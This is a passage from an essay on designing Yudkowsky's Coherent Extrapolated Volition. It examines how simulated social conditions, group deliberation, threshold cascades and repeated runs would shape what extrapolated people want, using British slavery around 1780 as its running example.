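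The rule about penalties is too broad. It would forbid the freed man from refusing to shake the slaveholder's hand, because losing someone's respect is a penalty. But the refusal may teach the slaveholder something true about what he did, which a threat to burn down his house would not. The designer can make an exception for refusals that express an honest judgement, but that exception would also cover the visitor's hosts, who honestly found his objections to slavery childish.

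## Choosing whom to bring together and under what conditions

Rules about pressure limit how simulated people may treat one another, but the designer of a social extrapolation must also decide who those people are, how they make a living and what they have to fear. The table lists options for how much of social life to model, with each row adding to those above it.

| What the procedure models | What it adds for the slaveholder | What the designer must fix in advance |
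|---|---|---|
| Exchange of arguments | Opponents who answer his excuses | Which opinions take part, and in what numbers |
| Personal acquaintance | Trust, affection and shame | Who meets whom, how often and on what footing |
| A shared life with institutions | Laws, schools and workplaces that reward some conduct and punish other conduct | Who may own property, vote, teach or leave |
| Material conditions | Plenty or hunger, safety or danger | Wealth, technology, disease, and who has the weapons |

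### Exchange of arguments

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that nobody can justify a moral rule alone. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences of people generally following it, and that people have to find this out by actually arguing with each other. He gave two reasons why one person imagining all the sides is not enough. We easily misjudge what others need, and the best protection is for them to take part. We also understand our own needs in terms of values we share with our culture, and no one can revise those privately. Tam makes a similar point about national honour.

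In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or ideas of a good life. Since the veil hides everything that might set them at odds, Rawls thought that one of them, picked at random, could stand for all. Habermas objected that this turns justification into a monologue. Rawls replied in 1995 that the thought experiment only produces a proposal, which actual citizens then judge against their other convictions and in discussion with one another. In this discussion, which he called an "omnilogue", a philosopher's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's.

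This reply is of little use to a designer of CEV, because the machine acts on its result. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and answer yes or no, but one person with a veto is not a discussion among citizens. Habermas's position is also a problem for a designer who simulates the debate, since a machine that predicts what everybody would say is still imagining all the sides. Taken strictly, his position rules out both kinds of extrapolation, but his reasons support a weaker conclusion. An accurate account of the freed man's needs would correct the slaveholder's mistakes about them, whether or not the two ever talk. Revising shared values, however, takes several people who respond to one another, which favours modelling a debate.

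Groups reason far better than individuals on some problems. In one version of the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose E alone or E and 4. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a selection task to 143 students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% found the answer, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six.

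Later studies found the same kind of gain. *The Benefits of Argumentation Are Cross-Culturally Robust* (Mercier and colleagues, 2016) reports it among Japanese participants. For *DeliData*, Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos collected 500 online group chats about the task. In 64% of them, the group found a better solution than its members had found alone. Of the groups that ended with the correct answer, 43.8% had no member who had solved the problem beforehand, so these groups weren't just copying their cleverest member.

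Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people reasoning alone tend to look for reasons to believe what they already believe, and settle for weak ones, but are more demanding when they judge someone else's reasons. In a discussion, each person can therefore make a one-sided case and leave the others to find its flaws. Mercier and Sperber apply this account to morality in *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason*.

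Mercier and Sperber's example of solitary reasoning is Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal and owned nearly two hundred slaves. He opposed immediate emancipation, arguing that it would end in a race war, and added a list of supposed defects of black people. The list contradicted itself, saying both that they seemed to need less sleep than whites and that they were disposed to sleep. George Washington, who was less inventive at justifying slavery, freed his slaves in his will. If Mercier and Sperber are right, a slaveholder who "thought faster" might become more like Jefferson and find more arguments for keeping his slaves.

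The card problem has an answer that people recognise once somebody explains it, and moral questions may not. Mercier and Sperber try to avoid this difficulty with a question on which adults agree. Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen told children about one boy who accidentally broke six cups behind a door and another who broke one cup while trying to take sweets. Most nine-year-olds thought the first boy was naughtier. When pairs who disagreed talked it over, they were five times more likely to settle on the second boy. The arguments may have persuaded them, but the children who chose the second boy may also have been more confident, or have heard the right answer from their parents.

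This doesn't show that people need to be in a room together. In *Arguments, More than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave individuals written arguments against their answers to problems of this kind. Many switched to the correct answer, and hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. A reasoning-only procedure could supply such arguments too, although replying to a person's latest justification for their answer requires at least a crude model of an opponent.

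Discussion can also make judgement worse. Myers and Bishop (1970), in *Discussion Effects on Racial Attitudes*, put American high-school students into groups with similar racial attitudes. Discussing racial questions moved the more and less prejudiced groups further apart, an effect psychologists call group polarization. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, found the same effect among about sixty Colorado residents who discussed climate policy, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. People's anonymous answers shifted too, so they weren't just saying what their group wanted to hear.

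These groups mostly heard arguments for what they already believed, which suggests bringing together people who disagree. In Omagh, a Northern Irish town where a bomb killed 29 people in 1998, researchers later brought Catholics and Protestants together to discuss education. According to Mercier and Sperber, the participants didn't polarize, even over religiously mixed schools. They changed their minds on several points and came away knowing much more about education policy. A moderator and a fairly practical subject may have helped as much as the mix of participants did.

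Mixing people with different views works only if someone in the group holds the missing opinion. A designer who sampled British opinion in 1780 would have found few people ready to attack the slave trade. The machine could assign somebody to argue each neglected view, but the designer would have to decide how many views deserve an advocate. A group of one abolitionist and nine planters would also have a different experience from a group of five and five, even if both groups heard the same arguments.

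### Personal acquaintance

A good argument from a stranger may fail to persuade. Mercier and Sperber describe two friends who disagree about climate change because they trust different experts. When one can't answer an argument, he reasonably assumes that his experts could. A slaveholder who can't answer an abolitionist may likewise assume that his minister could. Getting to know the abolitionist might change whom he trusts, and the participants in Omagh did find each other more trustworthy and more open to reason than they had expected. The sports league trials give another reason to model people getting to know each other, since being on the same team changed how people treated each other in ways that just meeting didn't.

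The designer now has to choose who meets whom. Suppose everyone in the simulation gets to know 1,000 others over fifty years. Choosing them at random would have worked badly in 1780, even though it sounds fair. If 500,000 of the world's roughly 900 million people were enslaved in British colonies, a Briton who met 1,000 people at random would have a 57% chance of meeting none of them. Choosing only his likely neighbours would be more realistic, but would make him even less likely to meet anyone enslaved there.

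A better rule would be to introduce people to those their conduct affects. It doesn't mention slavery, and both sides could apply it. But the designer still has to decide who can be affected in a way that matters, and a slaveholder might decide that differently from an abolitionist.

More meetings between groups are not always better. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* discusses a common error in which people see one member of another group do something dangerous and conclude that the whole group is dangerous. They don't generalise in the same way from good behaviour. If 2% of a group's members behave dangerously, someone who meets ten of them has an 18% chance of seeing dangerous behaviour, and someone who meets a hundred has an 87% chance. Friendships may outweigh this effect, but the designer can't assume they will.

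The terms on which people meet also matter. A planter can know the people he owns for decades without listening to any of them. To change this, the designer has to change the law or who owns the plantation, which means modelling institutions.

### A shared life with institutions

Institutions determine what people can learn from living together. Buchanan and Powell point out that when a society keeps women or black people out of education and gives them only menial work, they have little chance to show what they can do. Everyday experience then seems to confirm the belief that they are less capable, which was the excuse for excluding them. A faithful simulation of a slave society would give the slaveholder fifty more years of such evidence. The facts he received under "knew more" would contradict it, but he might ignore them, as many Southerners ignored the example of Frederick Douglass.

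Great inequality can also destroy sympathy between neighbours. Buchanan and Powell retell Alexis de Tocqueville's story of an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution who wrote her daughter a letter full of affection and concern for the family. She mentioned in passing that the authorities had tortured the leader of a tax protest in the local village to death on a wheel and hanged thirteen others, and she thought this set a fine example. Tocqueville believed that such cruelty would disappear along with such extreme differences of rank. One letter can't prove this, but it does show that people can be capable of affection and live near others without feeling sympathy for them.

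Other institutions seem to widen sympathy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with a stranger, who has said beforehand which offers to accept. If the offer is too low, neither gets anything. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in many societies and found that people who lived with developed markets were much more likely to make fair offers. Buchanan and Powell take this as evidence that markets teach people to see strangers as partners, but Britain's highly developed markets included a market in slaves. Henrich and colleagues also couldn't choose which societies had markets, so something else about those societies may explain the difference.

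Hanno Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that moral progress happens in institutions rather than in individual minds. Institutions store what one generation has worked out and pass it on to the next. People also try new ways of living together, which shows that rules everyone had thought inevitable are not. If he is right, a procedure that improves minds one at a time may miss most of what made people's morals better. A defender of reasoning alone can answer that CEV asks only what people want, and that they could read about a successful experiment instead of living in it. This is a fair answer for experiments that somebody has already carried out.

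The designer has to decide whether the simulated 1780 contains slavery. If it does, the slaveholder keeps his power and his income. If it doesn't, people may grow up to find slavery repulsive only because it is strange to them, and the designer will have removed the institution the simulation was supposed to evaluate.

### Material conditions

Buchanan and Powell's main claim is that how far people's moral concern extends depends on how safe they are while growing up. They compare people to water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. This armour is useful among predators, but it uses energy and slows the flea down, so a flea does better without it in safe water.

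Hostility to outsiders also deprives a group of trade, alliances and marriage with other groups. Buchanan and Powell therefore expect people to develop a morality restricted to their own group when they grow up with signs of danger from outside it, such as infectious disease, raids or competition for scarce resources. Where those signs are missing, concern for outsiders can develop. Buchanan and Powell first describe this capacity for either kind of morality as a toggle, then say that a dial might be more accurate, since moralities can be more or less inclusive. They call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that is likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions.

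Buchanan and Powell cite work by Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill, who found that societies with more infectious disease tend to be more xenophobic and authoritarian. Such societies are often poor and badly governed too, so disease may not be the cause. Experiments in which signs of threat make people more hostile to outsiders are better evidence about causes, but they mostly measure quick reactions, not a morality developed over a childhood. Buchanan and Powell admit that nobody knows how signs of threat would shape a developing person. They also say that safety makes inclusion possible but doesn't guarantee it. The honour culture of the American South, for example, which they trace to herders in lawless country, long outlived the conditions that had made it useful.

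British abolition fits the theory only in part. In 1792, three-quarters of the House of Commons voted for gradual abolition of the slave trade. According to Mercier and Sperber, fear of the French Revolution and of Napoleon then held back every radical movement for years. That looks like concern shrinking under threat. But Parliament abolished the trade in 1807, while Britain was still at war with Napoleon, and the delay may reflect what politicians dared to do more than what anyone wanted.

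Buchanan and Powell argue that believing that outsiders are a threat makes people just as hostile when the threat isn't real, which is why politicians who want hostility spread such beliefs. Teachers in Nazi Germany had instructions to teach the Golden Rule and to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades". So the designer has to decide what simulated people hear about their world as well as what happens in it.

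This supports reasoning-only extrapolation more than it may seem to. If a false belief in danger narrows people's concern, correcting the belief might widen it again, and the clause "knew more" already covers that correction. Correcting the belief would be enough for a person whose hostility depends on his current beliefs. But a person who grew up afraid may stay suspicious after learning that he is safe, much as a flea that has grown armour keeps it after the predators are removed. Buchanan and Powell's theory is mostly about development, so it gives a designer some reason to model a childhood in safer conditions. It doesn't show how much an adult would change on learning the truth.

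### Whoever sets the conditions

If safety widens moral concern and danger narrows it, a designer who sets the level of danger partly chooses what the simulated people will want. Copying today's world wouldn't avoid the choice. Yudkowsky says something similar about his proposal as a whole: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." A copy of today's world would include its wars, prisons and inequalities, just as a copy of the world of 1780 would have included its slavery.

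Alex Flint, a critic of CEV, asks what kind of environment would make an extrapolated person wiser. He imagines researchers who believe in astrology. They build a simulated world and adjust it until it matches what they regard as common sense, so the planets in it govern people's lives. Someone who lives there for a very long time will come to believe in astrology, and the researchers will mistake this for wisdom.

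Condorcet might have made the same mistake about emancipation. If he had built his fear of freed people's revenge into a simulation, everyone in it would have watched immediate emancipation fail and learned to oppose it. Better evidence about how freed people behave would correct his simulation, as better astronomy would correct the other simulation. But a designer can't learn from any evidence how rich or how safe to make the simulated people, because the simulation is supposed to differ from the real world.

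The designer could look for conditions under which people judge well, whatever they conclude. Buchanan and Powell list several: good factual information, discussion that excludes no point of view, knowledge of how moral rules have changed before, and protection against predictable bias. Security might belong on the list too. Buchanan and Powell argue that for our distant ancestors, wrongly trusting a stranger could be fatal, while wrongly distrusting one only lost them a chance to cooperate. People who feel threatened therefore tend to see more danger than there is. This is a reason to make simulated people safe even if the designer isn't trying to make them more inclusive. However, people who have always been safe may see less danger than there is.

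Buchanan and Powell concede that a society may have to make some moral progress before it can recognise good conditions for moral judgment. The British of 1780 would have accepted the rule "exclude no point of view" but would never have thought to ask the enslaved people on slave ships.

### Ways to avoid choosing

The designer could let people choose the conditions themselves, following Yudkowsky's rule that a volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But people who are to grow up together need one world, and they will ask for different ones. A slaveholder, for example, will ask for a plantation. Rawls's veil of ignorance would help here. If a plantation had nine enslaved people to every owner, someone who didn't know his place on it would have a 90% chance of being enslaved, and would probably ask for a different world. But the veil makes the slaveholder consider everyone's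 position impartially, which he has so far refused to do, so the designer has again supplied a moral principle. People also tend to choose a world because it would be pleasant, and such a world may not teach them the most.

The designer could also give all participants equal power. Anderson's view that power distorts moral judgement supports this, and so do Buchanan and Powell. A slaveholder could object that equality is exactly what he disputes. The designer has a good answer, because CEV already gives the slaveholder no more weight than anyone else. Yudkowsky holds that even the programmers deserve no larger vote than other people, so equal power in the simulation extends an assumption that CEV starts with.

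Equal power is harder to specify than an equal vote. Even with equal votes, five enslaved people among ninety-five planters would lose every election, and they might need a right to leave, or land of their own, before anyone had to take them seriously. The designer must also decide who takes part. Yudkowsky would begin with the people who exist today and let their volition decide whether to admit chimpanzees in the next round. In a simulation, chimpanzees would then have no power during the years when people formed their views about them.

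The designer could also run the simulation under many conditions, rich and poor, safe and dangerous, and keep only what people want in all of them. This would remove wishes that depend on one unusual setting. It would probably also remove much moral growth because, if Buchanan and Powell are right, concern for outsiders will often fail in the dangerous worlds. For example, the process would keep a rule against turning the solar system into paperclips but might drop a rule against slavery.

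If the rule requires a majority of runs instead of unanimity, the designer's choice of the mix of safe and dangerous worlds can again decide the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that people come to reject slavery in 90% of the safe worlds and 30% of the dangerous ones. If four-fifths of the worlds are safe, they reject it in 78% of all runs. If only one-fifth are safe, they reject it in 42%, which is short of a majority.

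Of these conditions, equal power has the strongest case for being held fixed, because it rests on an assumption already built into CEV. Varying the others is still useful because the designer can see which results depend on them. A wish that appears only in simulated worlds where people are safe may still be right, but the designer needs a reason to trust people's judgement more when they are safe, and can't present the wish simply as what humanity wants.

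### A nicer population

The designer could also change the people instead of their circumstances. Yudkowsky considers this as a fallback if CEV's result is so bad that the programmers refuse to run it. They might then extrapolate an idealised generic human, perhaps with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people in the "99% niceness bracket".

Such people might get along well enough to learn a great deal from one another. But someone has to measure niceness, and the standard will come from the designer's own time. The slaveholders who were affectionate parents and generous hosts might have scored very well in 1800. The imaginary people are also not the people the machine will act for. Yudkowsky himself objects to a milder proposal, which would extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. He says the judgement that compassion is better than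 hatred comes from somebody, and he wants the procedure to extrapolate that judgement rather than take it for granted.

His warning about the fallback applies equally to choosing conditions. He calls it gerrymandering to search through workable options for one that suits you especially well. He would allow about three tries, which he equates with 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since a choice among *n* options gives log₂ *n* bits. He thinks anyone who needs more than that is incompetent.

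A designer setting five conditions, each with three possible values, has 3⁵ = 243 combinations to choose from. If the designer ran them all and kept the favourite, they would exert about 7.9 bits of influence, five times what Yudkowsky allows. To stay within his limit, they would have to settle and justify nearly all the conditions before seeing what any simulated people wanted.

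## Checking whether the result depends on accidents of the path

Even if a designer has justified every condition in advance, two runs of the same simulation could give different answers. The people, facts and laws would be identical, but in one run an abolitionist speaks first at a meeting, and in the other he stays home with a cold. If that changes what everyone ends up wanting, the result is path-dependent, meaning that it depends on accidents as well as on where people started and what reasons they had.

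Living together makes such accidents more serious because people copy one another. If a million people each decide a question by tossing a coin, very nearly half will say yes. If the first person tosses a coin and everyone else copies the answer, either all of them will say yes or none will. Imitation can therefore increase what Yudkowsky calls spread, which is how much an extrapolated wish varies between possible runs.

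### A hundred people and one threshold

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how small the accident can be. He gives each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. He used riots as his illustration, but the model also fits opinions. People with a threshold of 0, whom he calls instigators, will act alone.

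Suppose a hundred people are deciding whether to declare in public that slavery is wrong. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before they will. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1. Those two prompt the person with a threshold of 2, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

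If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the instigator still speaks out, but the next most willing people each need to see two others do so, and they see only one. They wait, so everybody else does too, and only one person declares that slavery is wrong. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, and nobody has heard a new argument or forgotten an old one.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general rule. For everyone to join, the number of people whose thresholds are at or below the current count must always be greater than that count. In the altered group the count reaches 1, and only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so it stops there. It could have stopped anywhere, depending on whose threshold went up:

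| Change to the original group | People who speak out |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Threshold 0 becomes 1 | 0 |
| Threshold 1 becomes 2 | 1 |
| Threshold 50 becomes 51 | 50 |
| Threshold 99 becomes 100 | 99 |

If everyone in both groups privately thinks slavery is wrong, CEV can ignore the problem, because a machine that reads minds would find the same opinion in both. But some of the students in Asch's experiments decided that the majority must be right. When people treat each other's opinions as evidence, or learn from each other what a good Briton believes, a cascade changes what they want as well as what they say, so the machine would find different wishes in the two groups.

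### What the procedure should report

If the original group and the group that stops at 1 are equally likely, the average number of people who adopt the view is (100 + 1) / 2 = 50.5, which matches neither outcome. A procedure that returned this average would suggest an evenly divided society, and the machine might look for a compromise between two camps that don't exist. The procedure should instead report both outcomes, how likely each is, and what determines which one occurs.

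Yudkowsky asks for something close to this. He wants the machine to figure the result "both ways", compute the spread, and leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes don't converge. His example of a usable result is 99% confidence that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing. For Granovetter's hundred people, the corresponding range would run from 1 to 100, and it wouldn't show that 1 and 100 are the only possible outcomes.

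If a machine measured every threshold exactly, it might report no uncertainty in its prediction that all 100 people would come to oppose slavery. Their opposition would still depend on one person's threshold being 1 and not 2. To find such accidents, a designer has to make the machine vary inputs that are already known and check whether the result changes.

### Running the same society several times

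Sociologists have rerun the history of some small artificial societies from the same starting point. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

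In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose independently. Which songs succeeded also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Salganik and colleagues conclude that knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not remove this unpredictability. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

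*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, in which two of the same researchers showed people false counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) tested political and cultural opinions, which are closer to morality than musical taste is. The researchers recruited equal numbers of American Democrats and Republicans and randomly assigned them to ten worlds. Participants said whether they agreed with up to 20 statements about unfamiliar issues. In eight of the worlds, the colour of a statement showed which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with it. Participants in the other two worlds did not see this information.

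The parties didn't differ significantly on any statement in the two worlds without influence. In the other eight they did, but which party took which side varied. In one world, Democrats endorsed a statement about students' character and Republicans opposed it, while in four others the positions were reversed. The parties switched sides between worlds on at least 13 of the 20 statements. Across all pairs of worlds, the party more likely to agree with a statement in one world was less likely to agree with it in the other 49% of the time, about what chance would produce. People in any one of these worlds might easily have thought the division reflected deep differences between the parties.

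In this first version, with 2,271 participants, the party split among the first ten people to answer predicted the later split quite well, with a correlation of 0.67. The split in the worlds without influence was a weaker guide. (The paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.)

Macy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 2,310 people as a game, with a $100 prize for predicting which party would favour each statement. Before giving their own opinion, participants had to choose an explanation for their party's position. The parties still changed sides between worlds, but more predictably. The first ten people's opinions now predicted the later split less well (0.42) than the worlds without influence did (0.69). The researchers had expected the game to strengthen social influence. They think the game weakened it because people focused more on the content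 of the statement and less on what others had said about it. They arrived at this explanation afterwards, but it suggests that asking people for reasons makes accidents matter less.

It is also unclear how long the effects of these accidents last. Macy and colleagues report that Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the music data and found the eight worlds drifting towards the results of the world without influence. They found no such drift in their own data, but their design made it unlikely. Participants in the music experiment saw exact counts, so each download of an unpopular song made it look slightly better to the next person. Macy and colleagues showed only which party was ahead, so a few dissenters usually didn't change what participants saw. The designer of a simulated society must likewise decide what people can find out about each other's opinions. If they can see only which side is winning,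 the effects of an early accident may last for decades.

### Why moral views may be steadier

Macy and colleagues chose statements on which people had no strong opinions. They don't deny that deep religious or ideological commitments shape people's views on familiar controversies. They conclude that the outcome becomes unpredictable when social influence is stronger than the appeal of the view. The success of a moral view with strong reasons behind it might therefore depend less on chance, as with the best songs.

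Granovetter's model shows why. A person whom the arguments have convinced will speak out even if no one else has, so their threshold is 0. Suppose 20 of the 100 people are like this and the other 80 have thresholds from 1 to 80. Until 80 people have spoken out, the number willing to do so is always 20 more than the number who already have. Raising any single threshold from 1 to 2, or from 50 to 51, no longer stops the cascade. To stop it before it passed 80 people, an accident would have to hold back at least 20 people at once.

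But strong reasons have this effect only on people they move. The reasons against slavery were as strong in 1700 as in 1800, yet few Britons in 1700 would have spoken out alone. The slaveholders' side also had instigators. Running a reasoning-only extrapolation first could help by giving everyone the facts and arguments before they meet. More of them might then start with a threshold of 0, which would make the simulated society less sensitive to who spoke first.

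Real people also follow their thresholds less strictly than the people in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko changed his model so that people sometimes join too early or hold back too long. In their version, someone with threshold *T* joins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(0.2(*T* − *L*))), where *L* is the percentage already taking part. A person who needs two others and sees only one therefore has a 45% chance of joining anyway, so one missing threshold doesn't stop everyone for good.

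This randomness often made the outcome easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko drew groups of 100 from a population whose average threshold was 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everyone taking part, and the rest failed. With a little randomness, everyone in every group eventually took part, usually within 25 rounds. But groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before, and some groups that would otherwise never have got started became less predictable. A designer therefore has some reason to simulate large communities and distrust results from small ones.

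### The many-runs check

The obvious way to find out whether a result is an accident is to repeat the simulation with different accidents, much as Salganik and colleagues did with their songs. A designer could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the starting people, the facts available to them and the conditions already chosen.
2. Vary things that have no bearing on who is right, such as who speaks first, who sits next to whom and which argument someone happens to read in a bad mood.
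3. Run the simulation many times, and record what people privately want at the end of each run.
4. Keep the wishes that appear in nearly every run, and leave the other questions open.

A handful of runs isn't enough. If people fail to reach some view in 5% of possible histories, there is a 36% chance that a designer who does 20 runs will see none of those failures. With 100 runs, the chance falls to 0.6%.

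In the second step, the designer must judge what counts as an accident. The weather on the day of a meeting clearly does, but the American Revolution is harder to classify. Brown thinks it made the British abolition movement possible, so if the designer treats the war as an accident and leaves it out of half the runs, opposition to slavery may disappear from many of those runs. One solution is to ask what people learned from the war. If they learned that slavery was a choice, the designer can supply that fact in every run. If the war only made opposition to slavery fashionable, the designer should want to know whether the opposition would have lasted without it.

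The fourth step can also go wrong, because wishes that recur separately may not occur together. Suppose that 20 wishes each appear in 95% of runs, and that each is missing from a different 5%. Every wish passes, but no run contains all 20, so no simulated society wanted the combination that the machine would act on. This could easily happen with opinions formed by imitation. Macy and colleagues found that the pattern of which opinions went together in one of their worlds explained only 3% of the variation in another. The designer therefore has to check whole sets of wishes as well as single ones.

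### Agreement from a shared mistake

Even if every run reaches the same result, all of them may be wrong in the same way. A thousand simulations of Barbados planters living among other planters might all end with the planters supporting slavery, however the designer varied who sat together at dinner. Comparing runs tests only the accidents that differ between them, so it can't detect a mistake they all share, whether in the starting population, the conditions or the model of human psychology.

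If the model is biased, more runs would only make its wrong answer look more certain. Suppose people would come to reject some practice in 60% of possible histories, but the model makes them too deferential, so they reject it in only 40% of simulations. Ten thousand runs would put the figure at 40%, give or take about one percentage point. Yudkowsky himself worries that simulations crude enough to contain no conscious people might be systematically biased.

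Macy and Evtushenko's model is another warning against treating a consistent result as a good one. With a little randomness, all their groups ended in unanimity, although the average member wanted to see a quarter of the group join first. The model doesn't account for whether the thing people are joining is good, so a proslavery movement with the same thresholds would also have won every time.

The designer can look for shared mistakes by using several models built on different theories of how people change, preferably from teams that haven't copied each other. Testing the models on the past would also help, but because history ran only once, the fact that abolition happened by 1807 neither confirms nor refutes a model that gave it a 30% chance. The designer would need to take many possible past changes and check whether roughly 30% of those the model rated 30% likely had occurred. Even this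 would be difficult, because past societies influenced one another and historians know far more about some than others.

### Disagreement that leaves little to act on

The runs may also disagree so much that hardly anything passes the check. A rule that kept only what recurred in Macy and colleagues' eight worlds would have discarded at least 13 of their 20 results. If answers to moral questions varied as much, the machine would have little information about what people want done about punishment, property or the treatment of animals.

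If the disagreement is too wide, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely". But leaving a question open has consequences too. If half the runs starting from 1780 condemned slavery and half accepted it, a machine that waited for humanity to decide would leave people enslaved in the meantime.

Yudkowsky's distinction between doing and preventing partly answers this. He imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. By the same logic, a moral view that appears in half the runs could justify preventing irreversible harm, even if it couldn't justify remaking society. The procedure would therefore have to record which views failed the check and how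 often each one appeared.

### What disagreement would mean

Yudkowsky expects people's extrapolated wishes to agree enough for what he calls "emergency first aid". He guesses that they are more likely to converge on more obvious needs. He also thinks the shared wishes of a whole planet might be much easier to predict than those of one person. He accepts that CEV fails if the spread is too large, because there would then be nothing that humanity could be said to want.

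A planet's population is easier to predict than one person if individual quirks cancel out, as they do when a million people toss their own coins, but not if people copy each other. The clause about growing up together therefore weakens one of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a predictable answer. A large population can reduce the effect of some local accidents, as Macy and Evtushenko found, but not of an accident that affects everyone, such as a war.

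Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, question whether we should expect convergence at all. They reject the idea that a society has a deep, perhaps hidden, objective that everyone's better self would endorse, so that all disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 paper when describing this idea. In their view, societies contain conflicts that "cannot be argued away", and hold together because they have ways of preventing and settling them. They see what people consider appropriate as often arbitrary. People follow conventions because of precedent, and approval and disapproval turn some of these conventions into norms. Leibo and colleagues also treat individual preferences as products of social life, whereas Yudkowsky's procedure starts from them.

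If this is right, each run produces another society with its own conventions and people who sincerely prefer them, and no further fact determines which of these societies has found what humanity really wants. The differences between runs then aren't errors around a true answer, so adding runs would show how varied human societies can be but wouldn't bring the designer any closer to an answer.

The criticism applies only partly to Yudkowsky, who asks the machine to act only where people's wishes agree and thinks it "quite unlikely" that everyone would arrive at a single moral theory. But his proposal needs some agreement to remain, and the theory of Leibo and colleagues doesn't assure that any will.

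The two positions are compatible on some questions. In every run with cars, people would probably want everyone to drive on the same side of the road, and they would choose the left in some runs and the right in others. The check would keep the wish for a rule and discard the choice of side, which is the right result under both positions. It might also reveal conventions that people can't recognise as conventions, since someone may feel as strongly about an arbitrary rule they grew up with as about a rule that protects lives.

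Slavery is a harder case, because whether the runs match depends on how the designer describes the results. If people abolish slavery in half the runs and only require masters to be kind in the other half, people in every run think cruelty is wrong, but they disagree about whether anyone may own a person. The designer has to choose the level of detail before seeing the results, because they could make almost any set of societies appear to agree by describing them vaguely enough, or make them all differ by adding detail.

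Leibo and colleagues would rather ask how people can live together while they disagree. A machine might follow this suggestion by protecting fair ways of settling disputes without intervening in the disputes themselves. People in most runs may well want this protection. But a society can settle its disputes smoothly at the expense of people who have no say in them. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared standards of appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good.

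### Whether reasoning alone avoids the problem

In a reasoning-only extrapolation nobody copies anyone, so Granovetter's cascades can't occur. But the result can still depend on the order in which a person considers the arguments. For example, a Briton might accept any principle that seems plausible and doesn't conflict with what he already believes. If he first accepts that the law may never take away property someone has paid for, he will reject the claim that no one can own a person. If he hears that claim first, he will reject the absolute right to property. His beliefs are consistent either way, but the order determines which side of the slavery question he takes.

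A better reasoner would go back and weigh the two principles against each other. This should remove many effects of order, especially if he has centuries to do it. It may not remove all of them, because by then he might have organised many other beliefs around the principle he accepted first, and those beliefs would count against giving it up. Other people can help, since an opponent may keep pressing an argument he dismissed too early.

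Accidents of the path are easier to manage if the simulation includes only reasoning. Suppose a million Britons think separately, each hears the arguments in a random order, and each has a 60% chance of coming to oppose slavery. In every run, 60% of them will oppose it, to within about a tenth of a percentage point. If they instead imitated one another until they all agreed, the same 60% chance might mean that everyone opposed slavery in six runs out of ten and nobody did in the other four.

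The steady 60% still isn't coherence in Yudkowsky's sense, because he counts agreement only between people whose own wishes aren't spread, and each of these people might have concluded the opposite. The procedure can test for this by giving each person the arguments again in other orders, which takes much less computation than rerunning a society. But if the designer gives everyone the same syllabus, whatever comes first will influence all million people in the same direction, and repeating the process with that syllabus will never reveal the influence.

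## Deciding how detailed the simulation must be, and whether its people could be harmed

A simulation of 1780 that shows what a slaveholder learns from the people he owns may have to include those people. If the machine models them in enough detail, they might suffer as real people do, and the procedure would then be practising slavery to find out whether it is wrong. Rerunning the simulation, to try other conditions or rule out accidents, would repeat whatever happened to them.

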